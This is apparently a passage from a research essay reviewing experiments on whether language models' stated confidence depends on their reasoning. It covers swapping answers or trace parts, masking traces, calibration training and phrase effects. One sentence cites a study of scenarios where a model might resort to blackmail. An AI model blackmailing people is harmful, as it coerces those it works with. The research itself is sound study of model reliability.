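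An experimenter could restrict the analysis to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This would help somewhat and is easy to do with data from an experiment like Podolak and Verma's, but those questions are probably easier than the rest. It is better to supply the same answer in every condition and ask only for the confidence. Welch and colleagues held the answer fixed when they masked the traces, but they measured the answer's probability instead of the model's written confidence. Podolak and Verma recorded the written confidence but let the answer change.

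Other explanations call for controls of their own:

| What might explain the result instead | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| The trace has already named the answer | Record the written number; with answer probability, mask the answer and compare with random masking |
| Hard questions produce both long traces and low confidence | Set the length of the reasoning and use the same questions at each length |
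| The trace contains a draft of the confidence | Don't ask the model to discuss its confidence while reasoning, or remove those remarks |
| The reader is judging the question and not the reasons | Give a second reader the question and answer without the trace |
| An early assessment shaped both the trace and the number | Keep the question and answer, and hide or replace the finished trace |

Adding the second reader in the table would make the reader test much more informative. If it predicts the stated confidence as well as the first reader does, the trace adds no predictive information beyond the question and answer. A stricter test is to sample many traces for one question, keep those that end in the same answer, and check whether a reader can tell which ones led to high stated confidence. Because the question is the same for every trace, its difficulty can't explain the reader's success.

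This stricter test still doesn't rule out the possibility in the last row of the table. Because sampling is random, an early choice in a trace could leave the network in a less certain state that affects everything it writes afterwards, including the confidence number. To rule that out, the experimenter has to change the finished text.

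## Change the reasons and see whether confidence changes

An experimenter can change the finished text by keeping the question the same, replacing one part of what the model wrote, and asking for the confidence again. Suppose a trace contains a description of an image, a calculation and an answer. The experimenter can replace the description and leave the calculation and answer alone. If the confidence changes, the new description caused it, because nothing else is different.

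Researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to every possible confidence rating before and after they change its reasons. Comparing only the ratings it writes would miss effects too small to change the written rating. For example, a model might write "9" both times but give "7" a much higher probability the second time.

### Measuring the change

*Expected confidence* is the average rating, weighted by probability. For ratings from 0 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

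μ = Σ (c/10) · P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of rating c. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far two distributions, P and Q, lie from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ · Σ P(c) · log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ · Σ Q(c) · log(Q(c)/M(c))

JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no rating in common.

Suppose that with its original reasons a model gives "9" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2. With the replacement, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Expected confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.72. For the JSD, M is 0.6 for "9" and 0.4 for "6", and with natural logarithms

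½ · [0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4)] = 0.046

½ · [0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4)] = 0.041

The JSD is the sum, about 0.086, out of a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693.

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) and *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) both treat two distributions as similar if their JSD is at most 0.1. With natural logarithms, the example meets that threshold and so shows no real change, although expected confidence fell by 12 points. With base-2 logarithms, its JSD is 0.125, which counts as a change. *ADVICE* gives ln 2 as the maximum JSD, so it uses natural logarithms. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* gives a maximum of 1, which implies base 2, but the widest spread of values it describes stops at about 0.7, so it may use natural logarithms too.

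JSD also doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. If the example had used "9" and "1" instead of "9" and "6", the JSD would be the same, but expected confidence would fall from 0.74 to 0.42. A model that switches from always writing "9" to always writing "8" gets the maximum JSD, even though its expected confidence changes by only 0.1. JSD also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell. It is useful for detecting a change, but we need expected confidence to judge whether the change was large or sensible.

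### Swapping the answer

Seo and colleagues studied models that gave a short answer and a confidence, with no reasoning in between, and replaced the answer. The result still matters here because reasons can affect confidence by changing the answer. If a model's confidence is the same whatever the answer, reasons can't affect it in this way.

Seo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B on trivia (TriviaQA), exam questions (MMLU) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). They sampled up to 30 answers from the model for each trivia question and used the options provided for the multiple-choice questions. They then inserted each answer, read off the model's distribution of confidence, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much two distributions differ, for every pair of answers. The values clustered close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, so the model's stated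 confidence usually changed little when the answer changed. They call this *answer-independence*.

Two wrong answers should both get low confidence, so a JSD of zero between them isn't a fault. On a question with four options, half of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong answers. Seo and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison of correct answers with wrong ones, and again found little change, with confidence mostly high for both. This comparison is much better evidence, and it fits the models' AUROC scores, which were between 0.50 and 0.56 on all three sets of questions.

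If the network's internal assessment of the answer determined its stated confidence, swapping a correct answer for a wrong one should have lowered that confidence. The result therefore counts against the common source hypothesis for these models, at least when they answer without reasoning, and favours familiarity or habit as explanations.

Seo and colleagues also used two methods of *attribution*, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each earlier token can influence a later one. The scores linking the stated confidence to the answer were lower than those linking it to the question. Integrated Gradients raises the input gradually from a blank baseline to its real values and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. Answer tokens scored below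 tokens with no bearing on the answer, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Such a marker seems unlikely to help the model much in judging whether an answer is right, so these scores probably reflect the format of the prompt as well as its content. The swap is more convincing because it measures what happens when the answer changes.

### Training confidence to depend on the answer

Having found answer-independence, Seo and colleagues trained it away. They took 4,000 trivia questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left one or two thousand training examples per model. The training then minimised the sum of four penalties. One of them preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The other three apply to confidence:

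L_JSD = max(0, 0.6 − JSD(P_correct, P_wrong))

L_margin = max(0, 1 − (μ_correct − μ_wrong))

L_sum = |1 − (μ_correct + μ_wrong)|

L_JSD pushes the two confidence distributions apart, but a model could satisfy it by being more confident in the wrong answer. L_margin therefore favors higher confidence in the right answer. L_sum pushes the two expected confidences to add up to 1, so a model that gives 0.9 to the right answer should give 0.1 to the wrong one.

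The table shows the results for two of the three trained models. SciQ is a set of science questions that were easy for the models.

| Model and questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.501 → 0.659 |
| Gemma, LogiQA | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.509 → 0.578 |
| Gemma, SciQ | 0.049 → 0.142 | 0.503 → 0.726 |
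| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.692 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 0.538 → 0.230 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.037 → 0.079 | 0.520 → 0.734 |

On the first three sets of questions, accuracy changed by at most about three points, so most of the gain comes from better confidence rather than better answers. On SciQ, ECE got worse while AUROC improved. The models got over 90% of those questions right, so before training their uniformly high confidence was accurate on average but did not help pick out errors.

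Seo and colleagues also replaced the answer with padding tokens of the same length. Before training, the models' confidence stayed high even with the answer missing. After training, removing the answer lowered it substantially, so the trained models' confidence depends on the answer. They also argue that neglect of the answer is the main cause of overconfidence, which is harder to establish. ConfTuner, an existing method, trains confidence directly against correctness without contrasting two answers. On TriviaQA, it gave Gemma an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.827, at least as good as the results of the contrastive training. ConfTuner may also make confidence depend on the answer, but we can't tell from this comparison.

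Confidence isn't independent of the answer in every model, either. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's own wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. When the model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, for example, the substitutes were "politician" and "political leader" (both correct), "priest" and "board game". All four kinds lowered the model's preference for high ratings over low ones by similar amounts. So confidence depended on which answer the model saw but hardly at all on whether that answer was true. Zhao and colleagues had selected questions on which inserting the truth sharply reduced confidence, so the size of the effect isn't typical, but it shows that swapping the answer can change confidence a lot even when confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Kumaran and colleagues likewise argue from a network's activations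 that stated confidence reflects how well the answer fits the question.

### Swapping parts of the trace

Yang and colleagues extended the test to models that reason before answering. They studied vision-language models and divided each trace into a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer. They mainly compare Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, the same model after reinforcement learning to make its stated confidence more accurate. The original gives one confidence rating from 0 to 10. The calibrated version rates its vision and its reasoning separately, and the two ratings are combined using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one.

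For each problem, a separate model wrote five alternative descriptions and five alternative chains of reasoning. Yang and colleagues inserted these one at a time and computed the JSD between pairs. To vary the answer, they kept the original trace and attached other candidate answers to it. The table gives the share of pairs with a JSD of at most 0.1 for four sets of visual maths problems.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
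|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely *trajectory-independent*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the trace, and that calibration training makes this worse. But their figures suggest that the original model's confidence does depend on its reasoning. About four in five reasoning swaps changed the distribution by more than the threshold, making reasoning the most influential of the three parts.

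The replacements also weren't meant to be worse than the originals. Yang and colleagues told the model that wrote them to keep the same answer and either describe the image differently but accurately or solve the problem by another method. If someone solves an equation by factoring and then by completing the square, their confidence in the solution shouldn't depend on which method we show them. A low JSD is the right result for two equally good arguments. The large changes in the original model could even be a defect, because they might reflect wording rather than the strength of the argument.

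Attaching a different answer should change confidence more, since the trace then supports a different answer from the one attached. But many of the pairs probably compare two substitutes, neither of which fits the trace. With five candidates, one of them the original, six of the ten pairs contain only substitutes. A model that rated every mismatched answer 1 would show no change in those six pairs, so it would score 60% on this measure, within the range for Qwen3-VL-4B, despite responding perfectly to the mismatch. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing correct answers with wrong ones.

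The way similarity was measured may also account for part of the apparent effect of calibration training. For the calibrated model, Yang and colleagues computed one JSD for the vision rating and another for the reasoning rating, then averaged them. Suppose a new description of the image changes the vision rating, with a JSD of 0.18, and leaves the reasoning rating alone. The average is 0.09, so the pair counts as similar, even though the two ratings behaved as separate ratings should. The original model gives only one rating, so its JSD isn't lowered by averaging. The difference between the models is also much smaller at 8 billion parameters, where the share of similar pairs after a vision swap was 64–73% for the original model and 70–79% for the calibrated one.

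### Hiding the trace

Yang and colleagues also hid the trace instead of replacing it. They blocked the model's attention to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the tokens in its own trace at the point where it stated its confidence. The hidden tokens kept their places in the text, and the answer stayed visible. Average confidence fell modestly as the hidden share grew to 75%, then rose in every model they tested when they hid the whole trace. They had expected confidence to keep falling, and take the rise as evidence that the models don't meaningfully use their traces.

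Another possible explanation is that the model lowers its confidence because hiding a random half of the tokens leaves broken text. Hiding the whole trace avoids this by leaving only a question, an image and an answer, much as if the model had never reasoned. This input is still unusual, because the hidden tokens leave a long gap between positions the model can attend to.

Partial masking also removes less information than it appears to. The network computed the activations of the visible trace tokens while it still had access to the hidden ones, so the visible half of the trace can retain some information about the hidden half. This may be why confidence fell so little.

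*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a related test on scores that are computed from token probabilities and used to pick the best of several sampled solutions. Shuffling the steps of the solutions, or blocking attention between steps, usually made little difference to the accuracy of the selected solutions. This suggests that the scores depend more on fluent sentences than on logical order. But Kim and Kim disrupted all the competing solutions in the same way, so every score could have changed a great deal without changing which solution ranked first.

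### After the model writes "wait"

Some traces contain remarks that look like doubt, such as "wait", "let me recheck" or "I made a mistake". Yang and colleagues found at least one such remark in 22.5% of traces from Qwen3-VL-4B and 57.2% of those from VL-Calibration-4B. In one case, Qwen3-VL-4B made six such remarks, gave a wrong answer, and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

To test whether such remarks lower confidence, they made two versions of each trace, one ending just before the remark and the other at the end of the sentence containing it. They attached the model's final answer to both versions and compared expected confidence. It changed by no more than two points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and it did not fall systematically in either model.

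The calibrated model's confidence often moved by more than two points, so it did respond to these passages, but it didn't consistently fall. Whether it should have fallen depends on the purpose of the remark. *Oops, Wait*, a 2026 paper that follows the probability of the answer through a trace, associates a "wait" before the probability jumps with reconsidering, and one after the jump with double-checking a solution the model already has. "Wait, let me double-check" is no reason to lower confidence. A successful check is a reason to raise it, but Yang and colleagues usually cut the trace before any check could finish.

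*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers at the start of sentences both before and after a model had settled on its answer. These words alone therefore don't tell us whether the model is still undecided, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes their function as actively disputed. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) takes a more promising approach, which is to count hedging and checking words separately and use the balance between them as a measure of uncertainty. A repeat of Yang and colleagues' experiment could make the same distinction and look for a fall only after unresolved doubts. (Whether the network has registered a doubt internally is a different question, which needs access to its activations.)

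### Scoring whether confidence follows the trace

Yang and colleagues turned these tests into two scores, which they call *trajectory-grounding scores* (TGS). TGS-self compares expected confidence with the model's own trace visible and with it fully masked:

TGS-self = average of [μ(C | trace) − μ(C | masked trace)]

TGS-pair compares a good version of one part of the trace with a flawed version and leaves the rest alone. For reasoning, it is

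TGS-pair = average of [μ(C | good reasoning) − μ(C | flawed reasoning)]

The reported figure averages this difference with the equivalent differences for vision and for the answer. Yang and colleagues interpret positive values of both scores as a sign that confidence depends on the trace, values near zero as a sign that it doesn't, and negative values as a sign that confidence changes in the wrong direction.

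| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Averaged over ten sets of problems, calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but both trajectory scores fell. The 4B model's −0.012 isn't distinguishable from zero (95% interval: −0.037 to 0.013), and the 8B model's −0.018 is just below zero.

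TGS-self has a basic flaw, however. A positive score means that seeing its own trace makes a model more confident on average. But as with confidence before and after reasoning, an informative trace raises an ideal model's confidence in some answers and lowers it in others, leaving the average unchanged. An ideal model would therefore score zero, however heavily it relied on its trace. A positive score isn't desirable in a model that is already badly overconfident, like Qwen3-VL-4B. So the fall from 0.043 to −0.012 doesn't show that confidence stopped depending on the reasoning. It would be more informative to report whether the trace raised confidence in correct answers and lowered it in wrong ones.

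TGS-pair avoids this problem because we know which version is flawed. To measure it, Yang and colleagues built *TGS-Bench*, a collection of 18,295 problems with good and flawed versions of each part. A 72-billion-parameter model, given the correct answer, wrote the good traces. A smaller model then made the flawed traces by changing one observation about the image or one step of the reasoning. Simple rules produced the wrong answers, for example by shifting the letter of a multiple-choice option.

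A planted flaw lowers confidence by about 5 to 8 points out of 100 on average, and all four TGS-pair scores are reliably above zero. At 8 billion parameters, most of this drop comes from changes to the answer, while changes to vision and reasoning have much smaller effects.

We should partly expect a small effect, because the changes are small. The edits to vision and reasoning altered fewer than 2% of the words in a typical passage. When Yang and colleagues showed both versions to an independent 8-billion-parameter judge, it identified the flawed one in 72% to 76% of cases. If it chose at random whenever it detected no difference, it detected only about half of the errors. A model asked for its confidence is shown only one version and isn't told to look for errors, so it probably detects fewer.

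The flawed reasoning also keeps the correct answer, so a model that has other support for the answer can reasonably stay confident, as in the Canberra example. This explanation is weaker for VL-Calibration, because its separate reasoning rating is supposed to assess the reasoning.

Even so, the results show that better calibration needn't make confidence more sensitive to flaws. A model can improve its ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each kind of problem, without checking any particular solution. In some cases the training seems to have reduced sensitivity. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday images that Yang and colleagues tested separately, the 8B model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011 while its ECE improved from 0.338 to 0.246.

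### A verifier that does respond to bad reasons

Language models can respond strongly to flawed reasons in other settings. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied systems in which one call to a model proposes an answer with a *rationale* (its stated reasons). A second call, the verifier, receives the evidence, the answer and the rationale, and judges whether the answer is supported. On 400 questions that require combining several facts, they changed the rationale but not the evidence or the proposed answer. Some versions were harmless paraphrases, while others had a wrong name, date or place, or pointed to a different answer.

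When instructed to check the rationale, the verifier, a DeepSeek model, changed its judgement in 34% to 55% of cases where the rationale was corrupted. Without that instruction, it did so in 10% to 22% of cases. Paraphrases changed the judgement in at most 4% of cases, and repeating the original test changed it in 1.5%. These comparisons show that the verifier was responding to the errors and not to new wording or random variation.

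Zhang and Wu also tried leaving the rationale out. This changed the share of answers the verifier accepted by at most three points, whereas corrupting the rationale under the checking prompt lowered it by 34 to 51 points. Had they only deleted the rationale, they might have concluded that it didn't affect the verifier. A bad rationale can still lower acceptance when the evidence already supports the answer, even though a good one may add little. This is another reason not to conclude much from Yang and colleagues' experiment in hiding the whole trace.

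The verifier gives a yes-or-no judgement of support, not a stated probability that the answer is correct. Zhang and Wu asked separately, on 100 questions, whether the answer was supported, whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence, and whether the output as a whole was supported. When the rationale contained a wrong name or date, the verifier still judged the answer supported in 90% of cases, but judged the rationale faithful and the whole output supported in only 12% each. So a model can notice a bad argument and reasonably keep its confidence in the answer. From a single number, we can't tell whether it did this or failed to notice the problem.

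A human check of 42 valid corruptions found that the verifier had accepted 16 despite the error. Results on the same kind of test also varied widely between models. Corrupted rationales changed the judgement in 75% to 77% of cases for a Qwen verifier, 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2% to 8% for DeepSeek-R1, which may have worked out the support directly from the evidence. With this much variation, we can't assume that the results from Seo and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, who tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, apply to much larger models.

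### Designing a cleaner swap

A better experiment would keep the question, the answer and the request for confidence the same, and compare several versions of the reasons that differ in known ways. The table shows what this could look like for the answer 408 to 17 × 24. (A real experiment would need a problem that the model can't solve without the working.)

| Version of the reasons | What a fall in confidence would suggest |
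|---|---|
| The same steps in other words | Sensitivity to wording |
| Another correct method: 17 × 25 − 17 | Preference for one method |
| A mistake that doesn't matter: calling 17 an even number | Distrust of careless text |
| A mistake that matters: 17 × 4 = 58 | Dependence on the calculation |

If confidence falls only when an edit changes the part of the argument that supports the answer, it depends on that part. If it falls equally after every edit, the model is reacting to the presence of an edit, whatever its content. Repeating the request with the original text would show how much confidence varies without an edit. The versions should also match in length and tone, since wording might affect confidence even when the argument stays the same.

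The replacement reasons have to appear in the same place as the originals, because models are more confident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found an average difference of 18 percentage points in stated confidence. An experimenter who edited the reasons and also moved them to the user's turn could mistake this difference for an effect of the edit.

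A better test would also use replacement reasons that the model might have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing a reasoning trace in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model mostly had almost no effect, and the model often ignored them. Sentences the model generated itself at that point changed its plans more often. Yang and colleagues took their replacements from other models, so their results may understate how much confidence depends on reasons. An experimenter could instead sample many traces from the model for the same question, sort them into sound and flawed, and attach the same answer to each.

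The experimenter should then ask the model, in a separate session, whether the flawed version contains a mistake. If the model can't find the mistake, steady confidence is evidence about its ability to check arguments, not about whether it uses them. A case is informative when the model can identify the mistake and has no other support for the answer, but gives the same confidence as before.

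## Keep the argument fixed and see whether confidence still moves

If a model bases its stated confidence on its reasons, that confidence should change when the argument gets better or worse, and stay the same when only the wording, the order of presentation or the surrounding text changes. To test the second prediction, an experimenter keeps the argument and the answer fixed and changes something that shouldn't matter.

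A change in confidence is easier to interpret than no change. Suppose a model is 90% confident that 17 × 24 is 408, but only 75% confident when it gives the same argument after a page of unrelated text. Something other than the argument must be affecting its confidence, though the argument may also have an effect. If confidence stays at 90%, the model may be basing it on the argument, or it may write "90%" whatever the text contains. Stable confidence therefore supports dependence on the argument only if the same model's confidence falls when the argument gets worse.

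### Phrases that accompany high confidence

In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for wording that goes with high confidence. They collected reasoning traces from seven open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, covering maths, science, reading comprehension and everyday situations. To measure confidence, they appended "So, the answer is" to each trace and took the probability of the option the model chose. This answer probability tends to be high after any trace that has already named the answer.

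They then counted every sequence of one to five words in the traces and fitted a regression that predicts confidence from the counts. For each length of sequence, it chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2D) · Σ (y_i − f_i · β)² + λ · Σ |β_j|

Here D is the number of traces, y_i is the confidence after trace i, and f_i lists how often each sequence occurs in that trace, scaled so that long traces don't count for more. The second term, a Lasso penalty, pushes the weights of uninformative sequences to zero. A positive weight means a sequence tends to accompany high confidence.

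In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, some hedging phrases had positive weights, including "options hmm", "answer wait let" and "answer alternatively perhaps". (The sequences lack common words like "the" and "me".) Others had negative weights, as a human reader would expect. "Really stuck" had the most negative weight of any two-word sequence, and "perhaps" on its own also had a strongly negative weight. The same hedging word can therefore go with high or low confidence, depending on the words around it.

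Many of the other negative phrases come from the questions, such as "km upstream", "pythagorean theorem" and "divide total" from maths problems. Ozaki and colleagues pooled the five datasets for the regression, so a phrase could get a negative weight just because it appears in questions that are hard for this model. Some weights also depend on very little text. For example, "scored points total" appears only twice. In GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, many of the most positive sequences contain leftover formatting codes that mark the switch from reasoning to the final answer. A trace with one of these codes probably already contains an answer, which alone could explain the weight.

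As a check, they had the models rate each candidate answer from 1 to 10 after reading the trace, and used the highest rating as the confidence. The weights from the two methods correlated at 0.34 to 0.68, depending on sequence length. The phrases are therefore related to written ratings as well, but we can't assume that a phrase affects both measures in the same way.

### Encouraging and suppressing the phrases

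To test whether the phrases cause high confidence, Ozaki and colleagues had each model answer the questions again, telling it either to avoid or to use its five most positive phrases. The models were already overconfident, so if the phrases raise confidence, avoiding them should lower the expected calibration error (ECE) and using them should raise it.

| Model | ECE: normal | ECE: avoid | ECE: use | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: avoid | Accuracy: use |
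|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66% | 65% | 25% |

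Avoiding the phrases lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the seven models, but using them also lowered it in five. Ozaki and colleagues say that using the phrases increased overconfidence, which doesn't fit these figures.

Phi-4 mini's results show how badly ECE can mislead here. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, so Phi-4 mini's average confidence with the encouraged phrases was at most 38% (0.245 + 0.132). Normally its accuracy was 66% and it was overconfident, so its average confidence was above 66%. The instruction to use phrases that supposedly raise confidence therefore lowered it by at least 28 points. Accuracy also fell to 25%, about what random guessing among four options would give. Apparently the instruction stopped the model from solving the problems, and its answer probabilities fell as a result.

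Besides naming phrases, one instruction told the model that it tended to be overconfident, and the other told it that it tended to be underconfident and should use decisive language. When Ozaki and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 to avoid the phrases but left out the remark about overconfidence, its ECE fell only to 0.287, compared with 0.205 when the remark was included. The remark may therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Much of the improvement also came from higher accuracy, which rose from 27% to 50% with the remark and to 39% without it.

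When a control experiment banned randomly chosen phrases, ECE and accuracy got worse in all seven models, so the improvement depends on which phrases are banned. But accuracy fell by as much as 47 points, which confirms that banning words can badly damage the reasoning itself.

Ozaki and colleagues also tried a gentler method that needs no instruction. As the model wrote, they subtracted a small penalty from its scores for the unwanted phrases, making it less likely to choose them. ECE fell in several models and accuracy mostly held steady. This is better evidence that the phrases matter, because nobody told the model anything about its confidence. But once a model writes something other than "hmm", the rest of the text can change, including the argument. To isolate the wording, an experimenter would have to delete "hmm" from a finished trace, keep the rest and ask for the confidence again.

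### The same trace after irrelevant text

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, kept the trace the same and changed what came before it. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written for 500 maths problems and removed the last 64 tokens from each. They placed each trace after the problem alone, after a passage of Shakespeare followed by the problem, or after an unrelated exchange with a user. Then they asked the model to rate its confidence in its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

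The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so the table gives the share of traces that received the highest one. Rows show the condition under which the model wrote each trace, and columns show what preceded the trace when the model gave the rating.

| Original conditions | Problem alone | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
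| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an unrelated exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

The traces within each row are identical, so the reasons can't explain why confidence rises from left to right. The added text doesn't justify the rise either. On harder, olympiad-level problems, a long passage of Shakespeare lowered the accuracy of all five models that Rodionov and colleagues tested, so if anything it should make a model less confident. The irrelevant text also led to less further checking. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B continue from the cut traces, it finished its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the long passage and 21% without it.

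Zhang and colleagues had already found that irrelevant text at the start of a prompt raises a model's written rating. These results show that such text can do so even when the model has almost a whole solution in its context.

The effect is small in percentage points, though. The top two steps represent probabilities of 80–90% and 90–100%, so moving 28% of the traces up one step raises average confidence by about 3 points. In another version, the model gave a number from 0 to 99 and usually chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which is statistically reliable but would raise the average by less than a tenth of a point, too little for a user to notice. The shift matters more if software acts on a threshold, for example by accepting only answers that the model calls "Almost certain".

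The columns of the table also suggest that confidence depends partly on the trace. When no irrelevant text preceded the problem, the model gave its top rating to 62.0% of the traces it had written without such text, but only 41.2% of those it had written after Shakespeare. The problems were the same, but the traces written after Shakespeare were about 30% shorter on average and contained less checking, and some may also have reached different answers. This gap of 21 points shrinks to 5 in the column for 16,000 tokens, probably because the ratings there were close to the maximum, and not because the long passage made the model less attentive to its reasons. When Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of each trace, ratings were much lower, and the gap was 21 points both with and without the long passage. So both the trace and the irrelevant text seem to affect the rating, and neither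 cancels the effect of the other.

### Paraphrases, shuffled steps and added sentences

Rewriting a trace step by step is a direct way to change its wording while keeping its argument. Kim and Kim did this when studying how to pick the best solution by token probability. Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each maths problem, and another model paraphrased every step. The accuracy of the chosen solutions fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Cutting off most of each solution also made little difference.

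These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The chosen solutions were right 95.6% of the time before any changes, so most of the ten candidates were probably right, and almost any way of choosing would have done well. Also, the scores measure the probability of the text, not the model's stated confidence.

Kim and Kim shuffled the steps on a wider range of problems. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.1% for Qwen and from 32.0% to 30.1% for a Llama model, but rose from 32.4% to 34.6% for a Phi model. Some changes on individual datasets were larger. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, or 15 fewer correct answers, while Phi got 12 more right.

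Shuffling the steps of an argument can change the argument itself, so a stable confidence score isn't necessarily a good sign. If a solution finds x and then uses it to find y, reversing those steps breaks the argument, and a score that reflects the reasoning should fall. Swapping two independent premises leaves the argument as it was, so the score should stay the same. Random shuffling mixes the two kinds of change. A test of whether confidence depends on the argument and not its presentation should reorder only steps that don't rely on each other.

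An experimenter can also add a sentence to an otherwise unchanged reasoning trace. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss navigating a maze drawn in text. They stopped its reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence, and made it choose a direction immediately. In one version of the sentence, they wrote that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. In another, they wrote the same about its first choice. A neutral version had a similar form but named no move.

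The sentence in favour of the second choice offered no argument, yet it usually changed the decision. The model switched in every case where it had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it eventually made, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so Okcu and colleagues can attribute most of the switching to the claim itself rather than to the interruption.

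The experiment measured the model's preference among four moves, not its stated confidence. A sentence that names a move also makes the model more likely to repeat that move. But the design would work well for stated confidence. An experimenter could add "I have checked this calculation and it is right" to one copy of a trace and a neutral sentence of the same length to another, then ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. If only the first sentence raised confidence, the model would be responding to a claim of checking even though no check took place.

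### Similar reasons for opposite answers

If a model can write nearly the same reasons for opposite answers, something besides those reasons must also affect its confidence in each. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) looked for such cases by giving models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. The 200 questions were about facts such as a person's occupation or birthplace, half of them for famous subjects and half for obscure ones. In one version, the model answered first, and the user then presented a source with a different, wrong answer. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Each time, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer.

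In 71 cases on the obscure subjects, the same model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", converted the traces into vectors representing their meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The average was 0.784 for pairs with opposite decisions, 0.817 for pairs with the same decision, and 0.140 for traces from unrelated questions. The average for opposite decisions was thus 96% of the average for matching decisions.

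Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered in two traces whether the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it recalled that he discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted "politician" in one trace and rejected it in the other, with a confidence of 4 out of 5 each time.

The similarity score of 0.916 overstates how alike the two traces are. In the one that accepted the document, Claude raised the possibility that there was another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. This reason is a small part of the text, but the decision depends on it. The score mainly reflects subject matter, so two arguments about the same person will score highly even if they disagree on the point that matters. Removing "the document says" makes this worse, because when a model has to choose between a document and its memory, which of them it relies on may be its whole reason.

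The next table compares the models. The second column gives the similarity for opposite decisions minus the similarity for matching ones, so a negative figure means the reasoning changed with the decision. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and following the document across all questions and prompts. A negative figure there means the model was less confident when it followed the document.

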